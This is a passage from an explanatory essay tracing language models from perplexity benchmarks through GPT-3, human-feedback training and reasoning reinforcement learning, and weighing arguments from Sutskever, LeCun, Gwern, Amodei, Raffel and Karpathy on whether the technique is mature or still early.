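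The record kept falling for a while. *H-Transformer-1D* (2021) reported a lower perplexity than Transformer-XL with a fifth of the parameters. But by then the benchmark had stopped measuring what developers cared about, partly because its designers had put the sentences in random order. As Chelba and colleagues pointed out from the start, this makes the test useless for studying context beyond one sentence. In 2019 OpenAI tested GPT-2 on eight text-prediction benchmarks without training it on any of them, and it set records on seven. The exception was One Billion Word, where its perplexity was about 42, much worse than that of the 2016 LSTM. GPT-2 had learned from whole web pages, and shuffling the sentences removes most of the context such a model uses.

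The One Billion Word benchmark uses news from 2011 and earlier, so its text also went out of date. *No News is Good News* (Ngo, Araújo and colleagues, 2021) found harmful passages and outdated references to current events in it, and showed that performance worsens over time as the news changes. The paper also argued that the test rewards models for imitating the style of news articles, whether or not the content is true. Once developers trained on much of the web, they could no longer be sure that the test wasn't in the training data. OpenAI left One Billion Word out of its evaluation of GPT-3 in 2020 because a large part of it was.

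Models with different vocabularies could still be compared by their perplexity per word. Baevski and Auli also tried models that predict pieces of words, and multiplied the probabilities of the pieces to get this number. Perplexity became less important because people began using language models for different things.

### From ranking candidates to continuing any text

In 2010 language models were still used as Jelinek had used them, to help recognize speech. In Mikolov's experiments, the speech recognizer proposed 100 transcripts of each utterance, and the network helped choose among them. *Recurrent neural network based language modeling in meeting recognition* (Kombrink, Mikolov and colleagues, 2011) applied the same method to meetings and reduced the word error rate by a little over one percentage point. When the group released its software, *RNNLM* (Mikolov, Kombrink and colleagues)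 recommended the software as an easy way to improve existing recognition and translation systems.

Around 2014, translation researchers began to have a network generate the translation itself, word by word, instead of rank another program's candidates. The network used the foreign sentence as part of its context. The Transformer of 2017 also worked this way, and it could do only the one task for which it had training pairs.

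The next change was to use word prediction to prepare a network for other tasks. In early 2018, Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder introduced ULMFiT, an LSTM that they first trained to predict Wikipedia text. They continued its training on text of the kind they wanted to classify, such as film reviews, then added a small output layer and trained the whole network on labeled examples. With 100 labeled examples, it could match a network trained from scratch on 100 times as many. A few months later, OpenAI's first GPT applied the same method to a Transformer. The finished systems no longer needed the word predictions, but they used the knowledge of language that the networks had gained by learning to make them.

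Google's BERT followed in October 2018 and got much more attention than GPT. BERT is a Transformer that fills in missing words using the text on both sides, so the model that came to dominate the field that year was not a next-word predictor. Sam Bowman, then at New York University, checked the results that other researchers submitted to a public ranking. He told Quanta Magazine that the leading entries were increasingly old or simple ideas on a larger scale. As he remembers it, people commonly assumed that Transformers would not get much better than BERT without new breakthroughs.

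Fine-tuning, this extra training on a particular task, still required thousands of labeled examples for each task. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) argued that people would never collect that many for every useful task, and that humans usually need only a brief instruction or a couple of examples. The OpenAI team instead wrote the task into the text given to the model. If a text lists several English sentences, each followed by its French translation, and ends with one more English sentence, the most probable continuation is that sentence in French. The team called this in-context learning, and it requires no new parameters or further training.

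GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, had shown that the idea worked, but poorly. It answered only 4% of questions correctly on one test of factual knowledge. It scored 55 on CoQA, a set of conversations about short passages, more than 35 points behind the best fine-tuned model. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), nearly the same architecture. It learned from 300 billion tokens, which *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) traces to web pages, Wikipedia and books. It scored 81.5 on CoQA with an instruction and no examples, and 85.0 with several examples. Examples also raised its accuracy on TriviaQA, a quiz, from 64.3% to 71.2%, the best result of any system that had to answer without looking anything up.

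Brown and colleagues describe their method for GPT-3 as a fairly direct scaling up of GPT-2's model size, data and length of training. They chose to scale up partly because earlier work had found that loss falls smoothly as models grow. They trained eight models, the smallest with 125 million parameters, and the larger ones often benefited more from examples in the prompt. GPT-3 still did badly on some tests of reading comprehension and of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

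For many of the researchers in the oral history, GPT-3 was the turning point. Chris Callison-Burch, of the University of Pennsylvania, tried it on the subjects of his students' dissertations and concluded that he could reproduce five years of a student's work in about a month. Christopher Potts, of Stanford, set out to expose it as a party trick with logic questions, and after several attempts had to tell his group that he had failed. Yejin Choi judged almost none of the common-sense knowledge she got from GPT-2 to be good, but about two-thirds of what she got from GPT-3. GPT-3 was a larger version of a known design, yet it surprised people who knew that design well. Their accounts date from five years later, and are more reliable evidence of how surprised they were than of what the model could do.

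### Instructions and human feedback

GPT-3 continued texts, which is not the same as doing what a user asks. A question might lead to an answer, or to three more questions, as on an exam paper. OpenAI's remedy, which it applied to GPT-3 in a version called InstructGPT in early 2022, had three steps. The first was instruction tuning, on replies that people had written. People then compared several of the model's replies to the same request. From the comparisons OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, which gives each reply a score r such that

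$$P(\text{people prefer reply A to reply B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. In the last step, the language model wrote replies, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring replies more probable. A penalty for moving too far from the original probabilities kept the model from producing odd text that happened to score well.

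The feedback changed which of its possible continuations the model tended to produce, while the network design and most of the information the model had learned stayed the same. This improved the replies enough that OpenAI's evaluators preferred those of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with this training to those of the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large.

ChatGPT, released on November 30, 2022, let people use a model with this kind of training through a plain text box. Iz Beltagy, of the Allen Institute for AI, told Quanta Magazine that many of the problems researchers were working on "just disappeared" in a day. At a leading conference a week later, people asked whether that conference would be the field's last. Callison-Burch said he was prepared because he had had the same experience with GPT-3.

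The researchers disagreed about whether this was a paradigm shift. Tal Linzen, of New York University, said that five or ten years earlier he would never have expected to get a model to do something by typing an instruction, and that one interface now does everything. Anna Rogers, of the IT University of Copenhagen, saw no shift in the underlying principle. Since the word vectors of 2013, models had learned from large amounts of text in the hope that this would help with other tasks. Both descriptions fit the history, because Linzen was talking about how people use the models and Rogers about why the training works.

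### Reasoning

Users soon found that language models solve more problems when they write out the steps. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes two ways of prompting this from 2022. One puts worked solutions in the prompt, and the other adds the sentence "Let's think step by step". Each written step becomes context for the next token, so a model that writes more can do more computation before answering. But pretraining had only taught it to imitate published reasoning, which leaves out most false starts.

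OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, was the first prominent model for which reinforcement learning improved the reasoning itself. OpenAI disclosed few details. DeepSeek published a method in January 2025 along with its model R1. The model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and a program checks the final answers, or runs the code against tests. Every attempt then gets a score relative to its group,

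$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where rᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, leaving aside a small reward for the right format. If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success scores +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The algorithm makes all the tokens of a successful attempt more probable and those of a failed one less probable. It needs no human judge, nor any example of how to reason.

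In one experiment DeepSeek applied this directly to a pretrained model, without any human-written solutions. Its accuracy on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and over the course of training its answers grew longer and began to include checks and fresh starts. R1 itself also learned from a small set of written examples, mainly to make its reasoning readable. Both versions keep the Transformer, and both depend on pretraining, because a model that never solves a problem gets no successes to reinforce. Only the target of the training changed, from matching existing text to reaching the right answer. (Whether that makes it a new technique is a separate question, and a disputed one.)

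A frontier system of late 2026, one of the most capable available, adds a good deal of ordinary software to such a model. The model reasons at length before it answers, and it can write commands, such as to search the web, edit a file or run a program. The software carries out each command and adds the result to the text from which the model predicts its next token. This loop can run for hours on one task. When the text becomes too long for the model's window, the system can replace the older part with a summary and continue.

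## The case that language models are a mature technique

Take away the software around a frontier system of late 2026, and what remains is a Transformer that predicts the next token. An engineer from 2017 would recognize the network, and Shannon would recognize the task. People who call language models mature build on this continuity. None of them makes the whole argument, but their separate points combine into one with six premises:

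1. The training task is decades old.
2. The core design has changed little since 2017.
3. Recent gains came mainly from spending more on the same methods.
4. Each gain of a given size takes a larger increase in data, computing power and money than the one before.
5. Rival products are becoming alike and compete on price.
6. Known faults persist from one generation of models to the next.

If all six claims are true, developers have probably made most of the gains this technique allows. Models will keep improving, but each improvement will cost more, until further improvements aren't worth the money. Companies will then compete on price and convenience, and the next large advance will have to come from a different technique.

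The premises describe the past, so they support this forecast only if nobody finds a cheap new way to improve the same kind of model. They also support it only for the technique they describe. In 2007, when Google was training on two trillion words, at least five of the six premises were true of n-gram models. The sixth, that rival products competed on price, is harder to establish. An observer could have correctly concluded then that n-gram models were mature, but would have been badly wrong to conclude the same of text prediction, because neural networks later took 1.6 bits per word off the n-gram score on the One Billion Word benchmark.

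### Checking the premises

Sequence prediction is an old task, but its age is the weakest evidence that language models are mature, because a new method can serve an old goal. Age would matter only if the task itself severely limited how well any method could perform. The critics put little weight on it. Of those discussed here, only the technology writer Ed Zitron argues from age, and he counts only from 2017.

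Anyone can check the premise about design by comparing published models. Developers have changed parts of the Transformer. Many models now use a mixture of experts, which saves computation by sending each token through only a few of many subnetworks. EDUCAUSE Review's *An AI Plateau?* (2025), an opinion piece by the college technology manager Brian Basgen, says such savings may delay a plateau but leave the basic constraints in place. That is a fair description of the network, but it doesn't cover how models are trained, which changed in 2024 with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The premise is therefore much stronger for the architecture than for the whole technique.

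Basgen also thinks that improvement has come "almost entirely through scale". Two estimates from the research group Epoch AI, both cited in Raffel's *When will language models be good enough?* (2026), allow a rough check. Training costs grow about fivefold a year, while the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about three fifths of the combined growth and better methods for the rest. Cheaper chips would lower spending's share further. By this check, improvement has come mainly through scale, but not almost entirely.

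Few people dispute that inputs have to grow steeply for the loss to keep falling at a steady rate, but people disagree about how much a given fall in loss is worth to users.

The evidence on convergence is mixed. In his newsletter Where's Your Ed At, Zitron pointed out in 2025 that OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model almost immediately after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, which looks like price competition. But he also argued that the price per token of the best models had stayed about the same, and that a task had become more expensive because reasoning models use many more tokens, which is not how mature commodities usually behave. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* (2026), Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who now runs the company AMI Labs, blames the similarity of the products on a monoculture in which laboratories hire the same engineers and chase the same benchmarks,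 so that none can risk deviating. If he is right, the products are alike partly because companies imitate each other, and their similarity is only weak evidence that the companies have run out of options.

The argument from persistent faults is the hardest to check. Language models still state falsehoods with confidence, as they did in 2020, but this would show that progress has stopped only if they do so as often as before. A fair test would give the same tasks to successive models and count the errors, but critics often describe a striking failure instead.

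### Scaling as the part that has matured

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made this case well before ChatGPT, in a March 2022 essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". He argued that scaling laws were only observations that might stop holding, and that they didn't measure comprehension. He wanted to combine neural networks with the explicit symbols and rules of older AI. In his view, the mature technique is the attempt to get reliable reasoning from neural networks alone by making them larger.

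Ilya Sutskever, who was chief scientist of OpenAI while it scaled up its models and later founded Safe Superintelligence, came to a narrower conclusion from the opposite side. In the November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, Dwarkesh Patel asked him what laboratories should scale next. Sutskever divided recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, when people tried many ideas, and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, when companies knew that putting more text and computation into a larger network would produce a better model. Companies liked scaling because it was a low-risk investment, whereas research doesn't guarantee a discovery.

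In his view, this recipe has already produced most of the gains it can. The supply of text is finite. He said models a hundred times larger would certainly be different, but he didn't believe they would transform everything. He therefore expected a return to research, "just with big computers".

Sutskever's main reason was that models generalize much worse than people. He described a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first when told about the second. To explain how such a model can also do very well on hard tests, he compared two students. One practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, while the other practices for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career, and Sutskever said that today's models resemble the first. He suspected that companies make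 this worse by choosing reinforcement learning tasks with the benchmarks they plan to report in mind.

Sutskever thought reinforcement learning could become more efficient. In its simple form, each attempt gets one grade at the end, which applies to every step, including the useless ones. A value function would estimate during the attempt how well it is going. If the model finds after a thousand steps that an approach leads nowhere, it can learn right away not to choose that approach, much as a chess player who loses a piece knows before the game ends that something went wrong. But Sutskever thought this would only get the same results faster, without fixing the poor generalization.

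Sutskever's position is milder than the headlines about the end of scaling suggested. Two days after The Decoder first reported on the interview, its *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) added his clarification that scaling would continue to bring improvements and would not stall, but that something important would still be missing. He therefore accepts that returns on scaling are limited but doesn't expect a plateau. In his view, one recipe for improving neural networks has matured, but he still has great faith in the networks themselves.

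Thane Ruthenis also rejected the word "plateau" in *A Bear Case*, a March 2025 post on the forum LessWrong. He accepted the scaling laws but pointed out that they describe perplexity, which is not the same as general intelligence or usefulness. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and it falls when the model memorizes more place names as well as when it gets better at following an argument. He therefore expected larger models to keep improving, but less and less in ways that people would recognize as getting smarter.

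He expected reinforcement learning to make models reliable tools where answers are easy to check, but to help little elsewhere. He thought a model could solve only problems whose solutions occur in its training data, and others very similar to them. That would explain why a model can do one task and fail at another that people find equally easy. If he was right, models should also fail at long projects, because each step takes the work further from anything in the training data. In March 2025 he thought they were as bad at such projects as GPT-3.5 had been, but that view is much harder to defend now that the agents of 2026 can work on one task for hours.

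Ruthenis also argued from the effort that developers put into drawing out the models' abilities. If language models had even the beginnings of general agency, he wrote, it would have shown up in AutoGPT, a simple program from early 2023 that let a model give itself instructions in a loop. The history of GPT-3 is a good reason to doubt this, because instruction tuning and human feedback drew much better replies from it than prompting alone had. Pretraining can leave an ability in a form that simple prompting doesn't bring out. Ruthenis was open about his uncertainty and wrote that if models solved mathematics, that might invalidate the rest of his predictions.

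### Word prediction as the part that has matured

LeCun thinks the training task itself is inadequate, so his objection goes beyond scaling. In spring 2025, while still Meta's chief AI scientist, he said he had lost interest in language models. According to BlockTempo, a Chinese-language news site, his reason was that they had largely become a technology for product teams to improve at the margin with more data, more computing power and synthetic training text. In September 2026 he told an audience in Paris that they were not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, "les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine"* (2026). Either statement could be true without the other. For example, language models might offer researchers little that is new and still reach human-level intelligence through routine engineering.

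He gives two main reasons in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), a transcript of a public conversation. The first is that a model spends a fixed amount of computation on each token. Llama 3.1 405B performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter, or about 810 billion per token. After reading a question, it uses that same amount to produce the word "yes" or "no", whether the question is about the capital of France or an unsolved problem in mathematics.

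Reasoning models get around this limit by writing out their reasoning before they answer, since 10,000 tokens of reasoning allow roughly 10,000 times as much computation as an immediate answer. LeCun considers this a poor substitute for thought. He said people usually think by running through possible scenarios in an abstract mental model, and need paper only in special cases such as mathematics and perhaps coding. Programs can easily check answers in both subjects, so both suit reinforcement learning particularly well. Success in mathematics and coding doesn't refute LeCun, but his theory is compatible with more of it than his harshest remarks suggest.

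The second reason is that text contains too little information about the world. *杨立昆* (Yang Liang, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives LeCun's calculation. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, almost all the public text on the internet. At three bytes per token, this is 60 to 90 terabytes, which LeCun rounds up to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes per second, for a total of 115 terabytes. The child has therefore received about as much data through vision alone as the model has from all its training text.

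LeCun's arithmetic is right, but bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. One moment of vision is almost the same as the next, whereas writers select and condense what they put into text. Children born blind also develop normal human intelligence with far less sensory data. But they still touch things, move around and notice the results of their actions, so the objection weakens LeCun's calculation more than his claim that intelligence needs contact with some reality.

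LeCun would replace the prediction of words and pixels, but even his alternative learns by prediction. He has worked for years on systems that learn about the physical world by predicting what happens next in a video. Predicting every pixel failed because nobody can infer details such as the texture of a carpet that is not yet in view, and a network that tries learns little of use. His Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA) first turns the video into an abstract description, which can leave out unpredictable details, and then predicts the description of the missing part.

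Much of LeCun's case also depends on what counts as a language model. Asked whether language models could ever reach human intelligence, he answered that something would, but that by then "we will not be able to call them LLMs anymore". If developers gradually added lasting memory, planning and a model of the physical world to today's Transformers, and the result reached human intelligence, LeCun could say that this proved the need for a new technique, while his opponents could say that language models had succeeded. His claim can't be tested unless both sides agree beforehand on which changes would turn a language model into something else.

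LeCun and Sutskever both run companies that stand to gain if a new approach beats larger language models. The companies that sell language models have the opposite interest. These interests are a reason to give more weight to both sides' arguments than to their confidence, though they don't show who is right.

### A dead end or a finished product

In the same conversation, LeCun complained that reports had reduced his view to a slogan. He had called language models a dead end only for reaching human-level AI, and he considered them useful and used them himself. At the VivaTech fair in 2026, he described them as superhuman at translation and some coding. N-gram models were similarly useful in 2000, when nearly every commercial speech recognizer depended on them, but they were a dead end for building systems that could converse.

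AIwire's *Meta's Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun Questions the Longevity of Current GenAI* (2025) reported LeCun's forecast that a new kind of architecture would emerge within three to five years, after which nobody sensible would use language models as the central component of an AI system. They might still be used for the smaller job of turning a system's thoughts into words. Ruthenis expected them to be very useful tools throughout the economy by the 2030s, and Basgen suggested that they might change education more than the internet did, though less than the computer. All three think the technique is near its limits in some important respect, so calling it mature implies little about how important it will be.

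Zitron is much more negative. His 2025 essay is mostly about money and products, but part of it rejects the argument that these are still "early days". By then, the Transformer was eight years old and ChatGPT almost three. According to the Pew Research Center, 34% of American adults had used ChatGPT and 79% had heard of it. AI companies had received nearly a third of the world's venture capital in 2024. He argued that the early internet was obscure and lacked infrastructure, while language models had all the attention, talent and computing power they could need and still had no clear mass-market use. He concluded that the industry had rushed through the entire era of language models and that "we're nearing the end".

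Zitron's figures show that a shortage of money or publicity could not explain disappointing products in 2025. But investment and public awareness are weak evidence of how much better the technique can get, because a technique can become famous and well funded long before it has settled. His case for maturity therefore depends on his claim about usefulness, for which he relied heavily on an MIT report that 95% of organizations were getting no return on generative AI. That figure describes how companies were using the models of one particular year.

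Colin Raffel, a machine learning researcher, starts from the opposite judgment, that current models are already helpful for many things, and he thinks this may end the race. In his essay of July 2026 he borrows a parable from a talk by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski. By the mid-1960s airliners had been getting faster and larger for years, and some people thought commercial space travel was coming soon. Boeing was developing the 747, but its main hope was a supersonic airliner. Some sixty years later, airliners still look much like the 747. Supersonic aircraft could halve the time of an Atlantic crossing, but that wasn't worth the noise and the cost of building and flying them.

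The parable describes a plateau that can occur without a physical limit. Raffel accepts that scaling might continue to work, perhaps even to superhuman performance, but he asks when the improvement will stop justifying an exponentially growing cost. He suspects that this has already happened for some tasks. As an example, he cites the programmer Simon Willison, who asked Fable, one of Anthropic's strongest models, to fix a small display bug. Fable built its own framework for running the application and taking screenshots, and used a great deal of computation to change two lines of code. Raffel thinks a weaker model with suitable tools would have done the job better. He also points to reports that small open models running on ordinary consumer hardware come close to the best coding models of late 2025 when developers build good software around them. He adds that someone who wants a taco recipe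 doesn't need a model that can solve open problems in mathematics. He suggests that the wisest course may be to make good-enough models smaller.

This is the most persuasive version of the maturity reading, because it is compatible with nearly every impressive result and still implies that most users will stop paying for more. But the comparison with aircraft is imperfect, since a supersonic airliner burns its extra fuel on every flight, while a company pays for a training run once and can spread the cost over everyone who uses the model. Developers can also use a large model to train a small one, so a larger model may be worth building even if hardly anyone uses it directly. And while a faster aircraft only shortens the trip, a better model may do work that the previous one couldn't do at all.

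Whether a language model is good enough also depends on its intended use. In 2001, Goodman asked almost the same question as Raffel and concluded that no improvement to the trigram was worth the resources it required. He was right for the speech recognizers of the time. The later improvements paid for themselves largely through uses for which language models had no market then, such as writing software on request.

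## The case that language models are at an early stage

Goodman was right about the trigram because he was judging one method, and people who call language models early also want to judge one method, the large neural network trained on an enormous body of text. They date it separately from the much older task of predicting text. Laboratories have scaled up such networks in earnest only since about 2019, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks became a major part of the training about five years later. People who hold this view also argue that we use existing models crudely, so the models can probably do more than anyone has seen. The models still lack obvious parts, such as a lasting memory and the ability to learn after release. They have also begun to help build their successors, which should speed up all the other work. If these claims are true and better training keeps producing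 abilities that people want, most of the gains are still to come.

This view is compatible with the technique's long history. In 2022 the computer scientist Hang Li traced language modeling back more than a century, to Markov. He thought its essential character had not changed, yet he saw substantial potential in it. One reason was that the human brain runs on about 12 watts, while training GPT-3 required a large cluster of processors. The brain proves that a system can learn language with very little energy, but it doesn't prove that a Transformer can. Li expected more powerful models to replace GPT and BERT within years, so the potential he saw lay in neural language modeling as a whole rather than in the designs of 2022. He also expected future work on complex reasoning and on combining text with images, and developers have since made considerable progress on both.

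The number of years since 2019 is a poor measure of how much people have already put into the technique. Carlini estimates that the cost of the largest training runs rose about a thousandfold in five years, to tens of millions of dollars. Another thousandfold increase would bring it to tens of billions, which a few companies might manage, and a third would bring it to tens of trillions, which nobody could pay. A seven-year-old technique can therefore already have had a good part of the growth in spending it will ever get.

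### The last bits of prediction

Soon after GPT-3 appeared, Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) gave the fullest explanation of why getting better at predicting the next word should lead to anything like intelligence. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, follows a network through training and asks what it has to learn at each stage to predict text a little better. The figures below are his rough illustrations, not measurements from a single training run.

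| Loss, in bits per character | What the network has learned by then |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing, so every possible character is equally likely |
| About 5 | How common each letter is, and how often a space comes |
| 3 to 4 | Spelling and punctuation |
| Below 3 | Which words tend to occur near each other |
| About 2 | Some word order, so that a few sentences make sense |
| 1 to 2 | Consistent pronouns and imitation of genres, so that a few sentences in a row sound human |
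| About 0.7 | Whatever people know when they predict text |

N-gram models start to fall behind at around 2 bits. They can memorize more and more phrases, but they can't keep track of an open bracket or quotation mark.

As a language model learns harder things, its prediction error falls by smaller amounts. Gwern's example is the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A network that doesn't connect names with pronouns has to guess between "he" and "she", which adds one bit to its prediction error. The sentence has 73 characters, so learning the connection reduces the error by about 0.014 bits per character. Learning the letter frequencies reduced it by 3 bits per character, more than 200 times as much, though the network learned nothing from them about what any text means. When a story describes a character as alive and then, ten sentences later,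 as dead, the mistake adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character, even though a reader notices it at once.

Gwern concludes that "the last bits are deepest", because once a network has learned everything easy, its remaining errors are in passages where a person would have to think, for example about whether ice cream in a freezer melts or what a guest at a dinner is plotting. A network that predicted every text as well as people do would have to get these right too. He compares this with human decisions, where nearly everyone can climb stairs and pick up a mug, but one bad choice among millions can put a person in jail. A tiny improvement in someone's average decision can therefore matter a great deal if it affects one of those rare choices.

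Gwern also suggests why a network would learn a rule instead of memorizing examples. Memorizing is easier at first, but there are a million ways to add two numbers below 1,000, and a table of all the answers takes up far more of the network than the method for addition. With enough varied examples, the method also predicts better, so training comes to favor it. He presents this as a likely explanation and acknowledges that researchers disagree about why large networks generalize.

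GPT-3 was his main evidence. He calculated that it had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, and asked what another 30% drop might bring. But the GPT-2 figure is in bits, while the formula he used for GPT-3 gives nats, a unit 1.44 times as large. In bits, GPT-3's loss was about 2.5, so the drop was closer to a quarter, though the two models were also tested on different text. If anything, correcting the units helps his argument, because a smaller improvement in prediction came with the same jump in ability.

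The argument is strong as a claim about perfect prediction but much weaker as one about the networks that anyone can afford to train, as Gwern himself said. Computer scientists know several algorithms that would solve every problem in theory but would need a computer larger than the universe. He worried that sequence prediction might be another of these, that it might need more text than exists, or that networks might go on absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern explained that networks learn facts first because facts lower the loss a lot, while the ability to reason only rarely helps predict the next token. This is a problem for his own case, because training changes a network in proportion to how much each change lowers the loss. If the last bits are deep because they are so small, their small size also makes them hard to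 learn.

A LessWrong post, *larger language models may disappoint you*, considers an extreme case in which most of the abilities people want depend on a final reduction in loss too small for any ordinary test to detect. A network ten times as large would then get no closer to those abilities in practice. The post says enthusiasts expected the next enlargement to produce a smarter model mainly because the last one had. The loss alone can't show whether it will. A commenter in the discussion *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, who thought GPT-3 very important, pointed out that nothing about a score of 0.80 bits per character explains why a model should be useful there and largely useless at 0.90. Gwern's argument therefore explains how a small drop in loss can bring a large gain in ability, but a forecaster can't use it to predict which drop will do so or what it will cost.

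In a worked solution of a thousand tokens, the few that decide whether the answer is right make up a tiny part of the pretraining loss. Reinforcement learning can reward the right answer, so the training signal depends on those few tokens and not on the style of the rest. Where a program can check the answer, developers therefore no longer have to wait for reasoning to emerge from the last small improvements in text prediction.

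### A second curve

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that reinforcement learning is at an early stage. He starts from the idea that each tenfold increase in training cost brings a similar gain. In his made-up example, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40%, and a $100 million model solves 60%. Better methods and chips make the same results cheaper, and developers occasionally find something new to scale, as they did with reinforcement learning in 2024.

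Every company was still spending little on this new stage, so it was "very early on the scaling curve", and spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million brought huge gains. "Early" here means that the next tenfold increase in spending is still cheap. Going from $0.1 million to $1 million costs an extra $0.9 million, while going from $100 million to $1 billion costs an extra $900 million.

An advantage of this kind runs out. Amodei wrote that companies were already rushing to spend hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars on reinforcement learning. Going from $0.1 million to $1 billion takes four tenfold increases, and a company can make each only once. His claim was plausible in January 2025, and RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) made the same judgment a month later. RAND is a research institute that doesn't sell models. But anyone repeating the claim in late 2026 would need to check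 how much companies now spend.

People who expect further growth can reply that developers will find something else to scale, as they have several times before. Beren (2026), in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, lists parameters, computing power, data, reinforcement learning and the length of the model's reasoning as things the industry has meant by "scaling" since GPT-3. He adds that a clear law exists only for how pretraining loss depends on the number of parameters and the amount of data. His list supports the early-stage view, since an exhausted technique doesn't usually yield several new sources of improvement in six years. But it also shows why the view is hard to disprove. Whenever one kind of scaling disappoints, somebody can name a newer one and call it early, and without a law for the newer one, no one can say how far it will go.

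### Models that help to build models

By September 2026, Amodei was arguing instead that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He found this alarming and called on the industry to slow down. In November, he asked for laws limiting how fast AI may improve itself (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

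The public evidence is less dramatic. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. But code is an input to research, and engineers will produce more of it when it takes less effort, whether or not the models improve eight times as fast. Anthropic also wrote that AI that designs its own successor without human help does not exist yet and is not inevitable. Forecasters disagree about how close it is. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel (2026) hosted in November, Ege Erdil put the chance of a runaway improvement that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

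Even a large speed-up would support the early-stage reading only if there is still a lot to find within the present technique. In the S-curve formula, help from AI raises the speed, k, but not the ceiling, L. If language models are close to their limit, automated researchers will reach it sooner. They might also discover a better technique that isn't a language model, in which case AI would improve quickly even though language models were already mature.

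Amodei also has a financial interest in these claims. His 2025 essay argued for keeping advanced chips from Chinese companies, and the early curve helped him explain why DeepSeek's R1 was not much of a threat, since at that stage several companies could build such a model cheaply. Anthropic had sold shares to the public by November 2026, and they rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the second essay, according to a Reuters report cited in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (Parekh, 2026). Investors can take a warning that a company's product is improving dangerously fast as evidence of its progress. But the same essay announced steps that set back Anthropic's own work, including a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model. It would be wrong to dismiss his view as salesmanship, but it needs support from people who can check the figures and don't own Anthropic shares.

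### Crude use

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, bases his case more on how people use the models. In September 2023 he wrote that seeing language models as chatbots was like seeing early computers as calculators. He said a new computing paradigm was emerging, "and it is very early" (quoted in Willison, 2023). He later called this paradigm Software 3.0. Buntz (2026) explains that in the original kind of software, a programmer writes the instructions. In version 2.0 the programmer collects data and trains a network, and in version 3.0 an agent receives instructions in ordinary language, looks at the computer it is running on and works out the rest.

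In October 2025 Karpathy sounded much less enthusiastic. He told Patel that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can, was still a decade away, and Fortune (2025) reported his warning that companies were exaggerating what agents could do. His position still supported the early-stage view, although some readers thought he had changed sides. "Early" describes how much is left to gain, and a technique that needs another ten years of work has a lot of improvement ahead of it, even if that improvement comes slowly.

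Two months later he had changed his mind about the agents. Alberto (2026), in *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic*, quotes his post of December 26, in which he said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. He sensed that he could be ten times more powerful if he properly combined the tools that had appeared over the past year. If one of the best-known people in the field thinks he is getting a tenth of what existing tools offer, most other users are probably getting less. It was only a feeling, though, and both the tools and the models inside them had improved that year. (His jobs don't explain his opinions very well. He did work at OpenAI in 2023 and was independent when he was most skeptical, but he changed his mind about five months before he joined Anthropic in May 2026.)

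Gwern made the same point about GPT-3 in 2020. OpenAI had built it on a network design from early 2018 and trained it only on text, and only to predict from left to right. People then tested it with bad prompts. He argued that testing a model can prove that it knows something, but not that it doesn't. The later gains from step-by-step prompting and human feedback support his argument.

The rule still requires care, since people can use it to explain away any failure as poor use. It is also weak evidence of how far the technique can go. An existing model has only so much unused ability, and once people have learned to use it, further gains have to come from better models. People can also use a mature technology badly for a long time. Factory owners took decades to reorganize their work around the electric motor, and much of the benefit came from the reorganization rather than from better motors.

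### Missing parts

Karpathy expected a slow decade mostly because of what the models lacked. Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, quotes his standard for an agent: an employee or intern whom someone would hire to work alongside them. An intern can remember a correction the next day. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after release, so a correction carries over only if software saves a note of it and adds the note to the model's input. In 2022, Gwern expected continual learning, the ability to keep learning without losing existing knowledge, to result simply from making models large and training them on new material as it arrived. He later wrote that research still strongly supported this but that nobody used it in practice.

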